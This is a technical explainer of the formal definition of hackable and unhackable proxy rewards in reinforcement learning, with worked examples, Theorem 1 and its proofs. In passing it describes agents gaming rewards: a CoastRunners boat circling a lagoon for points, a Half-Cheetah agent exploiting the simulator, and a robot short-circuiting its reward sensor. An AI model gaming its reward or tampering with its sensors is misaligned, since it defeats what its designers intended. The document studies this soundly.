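# Hackable and unhackable proxy rewards: the formal definition, its theorems and the dispute over its strictness

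## Rewards, policies and visit counts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward. Designers either write the reward as a formula or train another program to predict what people approve of, and the result rarely matches what they want in every detail. Researchers therefore distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent optimises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor results under the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Under their definition, a proxy is unhackable only if no change of behaviour that raises the expected proxy score lowers the expected true score.

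One cited example is a boat race from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game that gives players points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. They assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

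The points were the proxy, and finishing quickly was what the designers wanted. Circling in the lagoon earns more points than finishing the course, although finishing is better by the true goal. This is easy to see afterwards, but a designer would like to know beforehand, given the rules of the game, whether the two rewards rank any pair of behaviours in opposite orders. Answering that requires precise definitions of a behaviour and of how a reward scores it.

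### Environments, policies and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. It also has a probability distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The environment is everything in the model except the reward function. This separation is useful because hacking concerns two reward functions in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent has at least two actions, and that it can reach every state.

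A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state s and takes action a with probability π(a|s). Stationary policies are stochastic in general, and deterministic if they always pick the same action in a given state. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has finitely many deterministic policies, |A|^|S|, but a continuum of stochastic ones. Non-stationary policies may also use the history. For example, an agent in a hallway could choose left or right at random on its first step and then keep going that way. In this report, "policy" without an adjective means a stationary policy.

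The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, where a reward that arrives t steps after the start counts γ^t times its face value. Chance enters through the starting state, the transitions and the policy, so what a reward function assigns to a policy is its expected return:

J(π) = expected value of Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t)

Some reward functions also depend on the next state. Averaging over the possible next states turns them into functions of state and action, with the same J.

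A reward function thus orders all policies by J, with ties allowed. Only this order matters for hacking, since the definition depends on which of two policies has the higher J, not on the size of the difference. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, similarly treat reward as a way for a designer to express preferences over policies. They prove that in some environments, no reward function of state and action can produce certain orderings of the deterministic policies.

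### Visit counts

J depends on the policy in an awkward way. If the agent becomes more likely to take some action in one state, it reaches other states more or less often, and that changes how much its choices there matter. The way around this is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The visit count of a state-action pair is the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it:

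F(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The expected return then follows in three lines.

J(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} P(s, a at step t) · R(s, a)

J(π) = Σ_{s,a} R(s, a) · Σ_t γ^t P(s, a at step t)

J(π) = Σ_{s,a} R(s, a) · F(s, a)

The first line writes out the expected reward at each step. The second changes the order of the sums, which is valid because discounting makes them converge, and the third substitutes F's definition. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) gives the same derivation with every count multiplied by 1 − γ, so that the counts form a probability distribution. This rescaling doesn't change the order of policies.

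The last line is an inner product of two lists of |S||A| numbers, the rewards R and the visit counts F, which are multiplied entry by entry and summed. The environment and the policy affect return only through F, while R encodes what the designer wants. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts. For any reward, if one policy's counts are the average of two others' counts, its return is the average of their returns. Nearly every later result about hackable and unhackable pairs depends on this linearity.

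The counts also have a fixed total. At each step the agent is in exactly one state and takes exactly one action, so the probabilities for step t add up to 1, and the counts add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

### An environment with two states

Skalse and colleagues use a small environment with states 0 and 1 and actions 0 and 1. Each action leads to the state with the same number, so action 1 leads to state 1 from either state. The starting state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies. Policy 01, for instance, takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, so it stays wherever it starts.

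Policy 11 always chooses action 1. With probability one half it starts in state 0, takes action 1 there once, and never returns, so the pair (0, 1) has a count of 0.5. With probability one half it starts in state 1, which adds 0.5 to the count for (1, 1). It is certain to be in state 1 at every later step, which adds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so the count for (1, 1) is 1.5. By symmetry, policy 00 has counts of 1.5 for (0, 0) and 0.5 for (1, 0). Policy 01 is in each state with probability one half at every step, and so is policy 10, which switches state at every step. Since the discounted number of steps is 2, each of the two pairs that either policy uses has a count of 1.

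| Policy | Behaviour | F(0,0) | F(0,1) | F(1,0) | F(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | goes to state 0 and stays | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 01 | stays where it starts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | switches at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | goes to state 1 and stays | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each row adds up to 2, which is 1/(1 − 0.5).

If a reward function assigns 0, 3, 2 and 1 to the four pairs, in the order of the table, the return of policy 11 is 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 3. Adding up the discounted rewards from each start state gives the same answer. Starting in state 0 gives 3 and then 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 3 + 1 = 4. Starting in state 1 gives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2, and the average of the two totals is 3. The other returns are 1 for policy 00, 1 for policy 01 and 5 for policy 10. This reward function therefore ranks policy 10 first and policy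 11 second, with policies 00 and 01 tied for last.

A reward that looks quite different gives the same order. Suppose the agent earns 4 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and nothing for anything else. The returns of 00, 01, 10 and 11 become 0, 0, 4 and 2, each 1 lower than before. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state (here 0 to state 0 and 2 to state 1) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which no policy can influence. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two rewards order all policies alike exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward among an action's possible next states that leave the action's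 average reward unchanged.

That rule does not cover the boat race. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping bonus (a reward meant to help the agent along the way) that changed the optimal policy. A potential-based bonus could not have changed it, because the boat would have earned nothing extra by going in circles.

### Policies as points in a space

In each state, a policy's |A| action probabilities must add up to 1, so |A| − 1 of them are free. A policy therefore has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers in total and is a point in a space of that many dimensions. The two-state environment has two free numbers, the probability p of leaving state 0 and the probability q of leaving state 1. The policies fill a square, with the four deterministic ones at its corners.

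Visit counts have the same number of dimensions, although each policy has |S||A| of them. The reason is a balance condition that Milosevic and Scherf write out for each state: the total count of a state equals its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs. That is one linear equation per state, which takes |S| dimensions away from |S||A|. In the two-state environment the equations reduce to

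F(0,0) = 1 + F(1,0) − 2F(0,1)

F(1,1) = 1 + F(0,1) − 2F(1,0)

so the two counts for switching state determine the other two. Plotted with F(0,1) across and F(1,0) up, the policies fill a kite with corners at (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0.5), which are policies 01, 11, 10 and 00. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, state the general fact. The visit counts of all policies form a convex solid with flat faces, made up of every weighted average of the deterministic policies' counts. A linear function on such a solid reaches its maximum at a corner, and this is why some deterministic policy is always optimal.

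The square and the kite contain the same policies, but mapping action probabilities to visit counts can turn straight lines into curves. Averaging the action probabilities of policies 00 and 11 gives a policy that picks each action with probability one half in each state. Its four visit counts are all 0.5, and its return under the reward (0, 3, 2, 1) is 3. Averaging the visit counts of 00 and 11 instead gives (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75) and a return of 2, midway between their returns of 1 and 3, because return is linear in visit counts. In terms of p and q, the count for leaving state 0 is p(1 + 2q)/(1 + p + q), which is not linear. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that return is always a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

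Does any stationary policy have those averaged counts? An agent could obtain them by tossing a coin at the start and following 00 or 11 for the rest of the run, but that takes memory. A memoryless policy does it too. Divide the count of each pair by the total count of its state:

π(a|s) = F(s, a) / Σ_b F(s, b), where b runs over all actions

Here both states have a total of 1, so the policy is to stay with probability 0.75 and switch with probability 0.25. Its visit counts are exactly (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). The coin-tossing agent settles in one state for good while the memoryless one keeps moving between the two, but they have the same expected return under every reward on states and actions.

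Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that, with discounting, every policy has the same visit counts as some stationary policy, even if its actions depend on the history. Any weighted average of policies' visit counts is therefore also the visit counts of a stationary policy. Laroche et al. knew of no earlier formal proof of the equivalence, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) had already credited it to older work, including a 1988 proof by Borkar.

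Linearity also explains gaps of the kind Abel and colleagues found. The average of the visit counts of 00 and 11 equals three quarters of the counts of 01 plus one quarter of the counts of 10. The mean return of 00 and 11 therefore lies between the returns of 01 and 10, so no reward can put both 00 and 11 above both 01 and 10.

The theorems on unhackable pairs depend on whether a set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy together with every policy in this space that is close enough to it. In the two-state square, a small disc around the policy that picks each action with probability one half is an example. The policy at the centre of such a disc must give every action a positive probability, because a probability of zero cannot be lowered. A finite set of policies, such as the four corners, contains no open set. Neither does the edge of the square from 01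 to 00, which holds infinitely many policies but has no area.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the visit counts of an open set of policies form an open set in |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The proof relies mainly on the formula for recovering π from its visit counts, which fails only in states the policy never visits, where the denominator is zero and the agent's choices don't affect the counts. A policy that gives every action a positive probability visits every state, so different policies within an open set always have different visit counts. Small changes to any policy in such a set can therefore move the visit counts in every direction the environment allows.

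## What makes a proxy reward unhackable

Since only the order of policies matters for hacking, Skalse and colleagues look for one kind of disagreement between two rewards, an inversion: two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite order. Their Definition 1 uses J₁ and J₂ for the returns under the rewards R₁ and R₂, and Π for a set of policies. The pair R₁, R₂ is hackable relative to Π and a given environment if Π contains policies π and π′ with

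J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose R₁ is the proxy reward and R₂ is the true reward. The pair is unhackable if Π contains no policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The increase and the decrease must both be strict, so a change that raises the proxy return and leaves the true return unchanged doesn't make the pair hackable.

The workshop version, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), has the same definition but uses the terms "gameable" and "ungameable" for the pairs. The conference paper and the preprint have "Reward Hacking" in the title, but the online NeurIPS listing has the "Reward Gaming" title above an abstract about reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the definition unchanged for language models, where a policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt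 and J is the average reward over prompts and responses.

Whether a pair of rewards is hackable depends on the set of policies considered. In the two-state environment, the reward (0, 3, 2, 1) gives the policies 00, 01, 10 and 11 returns of 1, 1, 5 and 3. A reward of 1 for staying in the same state and 0 for switching gives them 1.5, 2, 0 and 1.5. Policies 01 and 10 form an inversion, because 10 has the higher return under the first reward and the lower return under the second, so the pair is hackable over the four deterministic policies. If the agent can only choose between 00 and 11, the staying reward gives both the same return, so the pair is unhackable. Removing policies cannot create an inversion, so a pair that is unhackable over one set of policies is unhackable over every subset of it.

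Whether two rewards are hackable also depends on the environment. The rewards (0, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 4, 0, 0) rank all policies alike in the two-state environment, but they become hackable if neither action moves the agent, so that it always stays in its starting state. A policy that takes action 1 half the time in state 0 and always takes action 0 in state 1 then has a return of 3.5 under the first reward and 2 under the second. A policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.6 in state 0 and always takes action 1 in state 1 has returns of 2.8 and 2.4. The first reward therefore ranks the first policy higher, while the second reward ranks the second policy higher.

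### Equivalent and trivial rewards

Two rewards are equivalent on a policy set Π if they put its policies in the same order, ties included. Equivalent rewards are unhackable because they never rank two policies in opposite orders. A reward is trivial on Π if it gives every policy in Π the same return. A trivial reward is unhackable with every other reward, since an inversion requires two policies whose returns differ under both rewards. A trivial reward need not be a constant function. In the two-state environment, the reward (0, 1, −2, −1), which is the difference between (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 2, 1), gives every policy a return of −1.

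Skalse and colleagues call both cases relatively uninteresting. A designer must already know how the true reward ranks every policy to write down an equivalent proxy, so the proxy saves no effort. A trivial proxy gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that an agent optimising an all-zero reward can end up with any policy.

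Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or the two are equivalent. Their abstract mentions only the constant case. Other unhackable pairs can exist over a finite set of policies, and the paper's cleaning robot example has few enough policies to check by hand.

### The cleaning robot

A household robot can clean any subset of the attic, bedroom and kitchen. It chooses a subset without randomising, so it has eight policies. Each room has a value of zero or more, and the return of a policy is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. The table gives the returns under five sets of values, each listed in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

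| Rooms cleaned | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

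Suppose the owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1), but asks only for the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy is (1, 1, 0). This pair is unhackable. If one subset of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another, it contains at least one more room out of the attic and the bedroom. The other subset can make up at most one room by including the kitchen, so its true reward can equal the first subset's but never exceed it.

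If the owner asks only for the attic, with proxy (1, 0, 0), the pair of rewards is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and has a true return of 2. A single inversion like this makes the rewards hackable, and it is the only one among the 28 pairs of subsets.

A designer can also include every room in the proxy but ignore differences in their value. Let the true reward be (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy (1, 1, 1), which counts rooms. An inversion would need a smaller set of rooms to be worth more than a larger one. The most valuable room is worth 2, less than the 2.5 for the two least valuable rooms. The two most valuable rooms are worth 3.5, less than the 4.5 for all three. The pair is therefore unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the pair becomes hackable. The kitchen is then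 worth more than the attic and bedroom together, which are worth 2.5, but the proxy gives the kitchen 1 and the other two rooms 2. The same inversion occurs whenever the kitchen's value is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5 the pair is still unhackable, because the two subsets have equal true reward and a tie is not an inversion.

Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that the omitted details together should matter less than any single detail the proxy keeps. The rule works when the remaining rooms have equal values, and the omitted room may then even matter as much as one of them, as the kitchen does under (1, 1, 1). It can fail when their values differ. With a true reward of (3, 2, 1.5) and a proxy of (3, 2, 0), the kitchen matters less than either other room. But the proxy gives 3 for the attic alone and 2 for the bedroom and kitchen together, while the true returns are 3 and 3.5. To avoid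 such inversions, the omitted room's value must not exceed the smallest gap between two different totals that the remaining rooms can produce. Here the totals are 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the smallest gap is 1, and the kitchen's 1.5 exceeds it. Skalse and colleagues say that they found no simple general rule for what a proxy can safely omit, and that one has to check that no two sets of rooms form an inversion.

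### Symmetry, ties and chains of proxies

The proxy (1, 1, 0) turns some ties into preferences and some preferences into ties. Cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen are equally good under (1, 1, 1), but the attic ranks higher under the proxy. Adding the kitchen to the attic raises the true return from 1 to 2 and leaves the proxy return at 1. Unhackability is weaker than equivalence because it allows both kinds of change.

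The relation is symmetric. Exchanging π and π′ in the definition gives the same condition with R₁ and R₂ exchanged, so it makes no difference which reward is the proxy. The earlier example therefore also works in reverse. If the owner cares only about the attic and the robot optimises (1, 1, 1), moving from the attic to the bedroom and kitchen raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.

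Skalse and colleagues admit that symmetry is counter-intuitive when the two rewards have such different roles. Considering only sequences of policies along which the proxy return keeps rising would not break the symmetry, because the two policies of any inversion, taken in the right order, already form such a sequence. One of the main objections to the definition concerns whether both directions deserve equal weight.

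Unhackability is not transitive. If it were, all rewards would be unhackable with one another, since a constant reward is unhackable with each of them. The cleaning robot gives an example without a constant reward. The pair (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) is unhackable, because a subset that scores higher than another on (1, 0, 0) must contain the attic and so scores at least 1 on (1, 1, 0), while the other subset lacks the attic and scores at most 1. The pair (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) is also unhackable, but (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are hackable. A designer who simplifies a reward in several steps therefore has to compare the final proxy directly with the true reward, since checking each step against the one before is not enough.

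### Why every pair of policies counts

Skalse and colleagues first ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, then replace this with an easier question, when optimising a proxy *could* lead to worse behaviour. By optimising they mean running a search, such as stochastic gradient descent (which adjusts a policy in many small steps), that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy returns, rather than finding the best policy. They assume nothing about the path the search takes.

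They call this assumption conservative but reasonable, because optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood, and its results vary a lot and often fall short of the optimum. Better optimisation can also change behaviour abruptly. Their example is an agent in Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Designers who can't predict which policies training will visit have reason to want a guarantee that covers all of them.

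A proxy can be hackable even when it has the same optimal policy as the true reward. For the robot with true reward (1, 1.5, 3) and proxy (1, 1, 1), both rewards are highest when it cleans all three rooms, so a robot that always found the best policy for the proxy would do what its owner wants. But suppose that partway through training it switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom. Its proxy return rises from 1 to 2, while its true return falls from 3 to 2.5. If training stops there, the owner is worse off than before the switch.

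With an unhackable proxy this can't happen. If the final policy has a higher proxy return than the starting one, and both belong to the policy set, its true return is at least as high as the starting policy's. The guarantee depends only on these two policies, so it holds even if training gets worse for a while and then recovers.

### What an unhackable proxy leaves open

An agent that optimizes an unhackable proxy can still fail to find the best policy. With true reward (1, 1, 1) and proxy (1, 1, 0), a robot earns the maximum proxy return of 2 by cleaning only the attic and bedroom, so it has no incentive to clean the kitchen. The true return can also fall, because the definition covers only changes that raise the proxy return. If a robot that cleans all three rooms stops cleaning the kitchen, its proxy return stays at 2 while its true return falls from 3 to 2. A trivial proxy gives every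 policy the same return, so the agent can drift from the best policy to the worst.

The definition also has no reference point outside the policy set. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose one, the baseline value, which is the true return if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below the baseline is detrimental, and performance above it is beneficial even if it falls far short of the best. Whether a proxy is hackable doesn't determine whether an agent that optimises it beats the baseline. For the robot, the baseline is 0, the return when no room gets cleaned. The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable, yet a robot that optimises it cleans at least the attic and so beats the baseline. A trivial proxy is unhackable, but in an environment where some policies do damage, an agent that optimises it may perform well below the baseline.

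### Earlier notions of a faithful reward

The earliest idea related to unhackability comes from work on reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves the optimal policy, as does potential shaping. Any other change can make the agent's policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

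Skalse and colleagues credit this line of work with the idea that two rewards are equivalent if they order all policies the same way. The 1999 result covers only optimal policies, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that potential shaping preserves the order of all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding a fixed term preserves the optimal policies of every possible reward exactly when it preserves the full order for every possible reward. Both hold exactly when the added term is trivial, meaning that all policies are optimal under that term alone.

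For a single pair of rewards, sharing an optimum is a much weaker condition than ordering policies the same way. The rewards (1, 1.5, 3) and (1, 1, 1) share an optimum, but the pair is still hackable.

Brown and colleagues judge the policy rather than the reward. They wanted a person to be able to check a robot with a few questions, as in a driver's test. A policy is ε-value aligned if, starting from any state, its true return is within ε of the best achievable from there. Skalse and colleagues, who describe unhackability as a notion of being "aligned enough", note that neither unhackability nor ε-value alignment implies the other. The cleaning robot shows both directions. Under the hackable proxy (1, 1, 1), with true reward (1, 1.5, 3), the robot's best policy is to clean everything, which is perfectly aligned (ε = 0). Under the unhackable proxy (1, 1, 0), with true reward (1, 1, 1), a robot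 that cleans only the attic and bedroom is optimal by the proxy but falls 1 short of the best true return.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) came closer to the distinction between proxy and true reward in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward, so the corruption function maps any true reward in the shower to 1. They model the boat race in the same way, with a high observed reward and a true reward of zero on the loop in the lagoon.

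Skalse and colleagues consider observed and true reward exactly analogous to proxy and true reward. They also treat sensor tampering as a special case of reward hacking, arguing that a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. Marklund and colleagues class both regret and ε-value alignment as measures that take the best case as their reference. Both measure the size of a failure, whereas an inversion shows only that two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and a pair of rewards either has an inversion or doesn't. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which extends the definition from pairs of rewards to pairs of transition models, calls safety from inversions ordinal rather than cardinal,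 and global because it covers the whole policy set.

Everitt and colleagues also proved that a learner needs some assumption linking the true reward to the observed one. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1. For any environment, there is another in which the true reward is 1 minus the original and a matching corruption function makes the observed reward identical. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true returns in the two add up to the number of steps, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. When every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

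To get further, they assumed that designers can guarantee that some states are free of corruption and can limit how many of the others are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward always stays close to the true one, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. Unhackability allows the two rewards to differ by any amount, as long as they don't rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders.

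## The case that only a fully faithful proxy is safe

The cleaning robot has unhackable proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward, but only because it never acts at random. Suppose again that the owner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1). The proxy (1, 1, 0) leaves out the kitchen. A robot that cleans both the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected return of 1.2 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. The unreliable robot has the higher proxy return and the lower true return, so the pair is hackable.

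Without randomness, one set of rooms can beat another on the proxy only by at least one whole room, and the kitchen can make up for at most one room in the true return. With randomness, the proxy return can rise by only 0.2 while the kitchen still adds 1 to the true return. Any probability strictly between 0.5 and 1 produces the same inversion. The robot's other unhackable pair, with true reward (1, 1.5, 2) and proxy (1, 1, 1), also fails when randomness is allowed. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. Cleaning the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 instead raises the expected proxy return to 1.2 but lowers the expected true return to 1.5.

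Few proxies meet this requirement. Once the robot can randomise, its return depends only on the probability that it cleans each room. Suppose it raises the attic's probability by a small amount a and lowers the kitchen's by b. If a reward assigns v to the attic and w to the kitchen, the return changes by va − wb, which is positive when a/b is greater than w/v. If two rewards have different ratios w/v, the robot can choose a/b between them, so that the trade raises one return and lowers the other. The same holds for any two rooms. Apart from the proxy that gives every room zero, only a positive multiple of the true reward avoids all such trades.

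### An inversion in the two-state environment

An agent that acts over many steps trades visits to states instead of rooms. In the two-state environment, let the proxy be the familiar reward (0, 3, 2, 1) and let the true reward be (0, 1.5, 2, 1.5), again listed for the state-action pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The four deterministic policies have these returns:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
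|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5 |

Neither column falls from one row to the next, so the deterministic policies contain no inversion. The rewards are not equivalent, because 00 and 01 tie under the proxy but not under the true reward.

The stochastic policy that chooses action 1 with probability 1/28 in state 0 and 1/4 in state 1 has visit counts of 1.35, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.15, and its return is 1.2 under both rewards. Policy 01 has a return of 1 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. Moving from policy 01 to the stochastic policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable.

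The tie between 00 and 01 makes this possible. The stochastic policy's visit counts are 80 percent those of policy 00, 15 percent those of 01 and 5 percent those of 10. Since 00 and 01 have the same proxy return, the small share of 10 is enough to raise the mixture's proxy return above that of 01. The mixture's true return stays below that of 01 because most of the mixture is 00, which has a lower true return. The same construction works whenever two policies have equal proxy returns but different true returns, provided that some third policy has a higher proxy return and the agent can mix policies. If the third policy has a lower proxy return, the agent has to mix it into the tied policy with the higher true return instead.

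The kite of visit counts shows how many such policies there are. Write x for F(0,1) and y for F(1,0). Substituting the two balance equations into the returns gives

true return = 1.5 + 3x − y

proxy return = 1 + 4x

Policy 01 is the corner where x and y are both 0. Another policy forms an inversion with it if x is positive, which raises the proxy return, and y is greater than 3x, which lowers the true return. These policies fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.6), which covers a tenth of the kite. Of the other deterministic policies, 00 lies at a corner of the triangle and the rest lie outside it.

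### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. If a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. The theorem holds in any environment that meets the model's basic conditions, whatever its transition probabilities, starting distribution or number of states.

Their Corollary 1 applies the theorem to the set of all stationary policies, which contains an open set, such as a small ball around the policy that picks every action with equal probability. If the true reward is non-trivial, any proxy over this set must therefore rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, give the agent no preferences at all, or be hackable. The theorem doesn't cover finite policy sets, because they contain no open set, but it does cover the sets of near-optimal and near-deterministic policies.

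### A short proof for agents with memory

Skalse and colleagues first give an argument for non-stationary policies, whose actions can depend on the past. Suppose that R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and non-trivial over all such policies. Then some policy π* has the highest return under both, namely any policy with the highest J₂ among those with the highest J₁. If another policy had a higher J₂, its J₁ would be lower, and the two policies would form an inversion. By the same reasoning, some policy π⊥ has the lowest return under both.

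Let π_λ be the policy that tosses a biased coin at the start, then follows π* for the whole run with probability λ and π⊥ otherwise. Its return under either reward is a weighted average of the two extremes, so it rises steadily from the lowest value to the highest as λ goes from 0 to 1. For any policy π there is therefore exactly one number α for which J₁(π) = J₁(π_α), and exactly one number β for which J₂(π) = J₂(π_β). These numbers are the policy's positions within the ranges of the two returns. Suppose that α is smaller than β, and let δ be the point halfway between them. Then

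J₁(π) = J₁(π_α) < J₁(π_δ)

J₂(π) = J₂(π_β) > J₂(π_δ)

and π and π_δ form an inversion. If α is larger than β, both inequalities reverse and there is again an inversion. Since the rewards are unhackable, α must equal β for every policy. Both rewards then order all policies by the same number, which makes them equivalent.

In the two-state example, π* is policy 10 and π⊥ is policy 00. Proxy returns range from 1 to 5, and true returns from 1 to 3.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, policy 01 is at 0 in the proxy range and 0.2 in the true range, and their midpoint is 0.1. An agent that follows 10 with probability 0.1 and 00 otherwise earns more than policy 01 under the proxy (1.4 against 1) but less under the true reward (1.25 against 1.5).

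A stationary policy's actions can't depend on the result of an earlier coin toss, and averaging the action probabilities of the two policies doesn't average their returns. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights gives a policy that leaves state 0 with probability 0.1 and always leaves state 1. That policy earns 1.57 under the proxy and 1.36 under the true reward, while the averaged returns are 1.4 and 1.25. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues say the argument doesn't apply to stationary policies.

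It does apply to the set of all stationary policies, but showing this takes one more step. By the result of Laroche and colleagues, some stationary policy has the same visit counts as the coin-tossing agent, and therefore the same returns. In the example, this policy leaves state 0 with probability 2/29 and always leaves state 1. Its returns are exactly 1.4 and 1.25.

This repair doesn't work for every policy set that Theorem 1 covers. For example, the set of policies whose action probabilities are all close to one half excludes policies 10 and 00, and it may also exclude a stationary policy with the right average counts. Proving the theorem requires an argument that works inside any open set, however small.

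### The proof for open sets

The proof works with visit counts instead of policies, since returns are linear in visit counts. It uses the fact that the visit counts of an open set of policies also form an open set. Skalse and colleagues derive this from the invariance of domain theorem in topology, which states that a continuous one-to-one map from an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space has an open image. The theorem applies because the map from policies to visit counts is continuous and one-to-one on any open set of policies, and both spaces have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

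Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set. It is enough to show that any two policies π and π′ in the set with the same return under R₁ also have the same return under R₂. By symmetry, the two rewards then have exactly the same ties. Since they also never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders, they must be equivalent.

The first step brings both policies into the open set. Call their visit counts f and f′, and let c be the visit counts of some policy inside the open set. For a small positive number δ, define

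g = c + δ(f − c)

g′ = c + δ(f′ − c)

For small enough δ, both points are close enough to c to be the visit counts of policies in the open set. Their difference is δ(f − f′), so under any reward, the difference between the returns of these two policies is δ times the difference between the returns of π and π′. Since π and π′ tie under R₁, the nearby policies do too.

The second step compares the points that tie with g. A linear function that is constant on a ball is constant everywhere, so R₁, being non-trivial, must vary within the open set. The points with the same R₁ return as g therefore form a hyperplane, which is a line in the kite and a plane in three dimensions. The points with the same R₂ return as g also form a hyperplane. If the two hyperplanes were different, they would cross at g and divide the surrounding ball into four wedges. In one wedge, the R₁ return would be higher than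 at g and the R₂ return lower. Any policy in that wedge would form an inversion with the policy at g, contradicting the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. The two hyperplanes must therefore be the same.

The third step returns to the original policies. The point g′ ties with g under R₁, so it lies on the shared hyperplane and also ties with g under R₂. The R₂ gap between g and g′, which is zero, is δ times the R₂ gap between π and π′. So π and π′ must also tie under R₂, which completes the proof.

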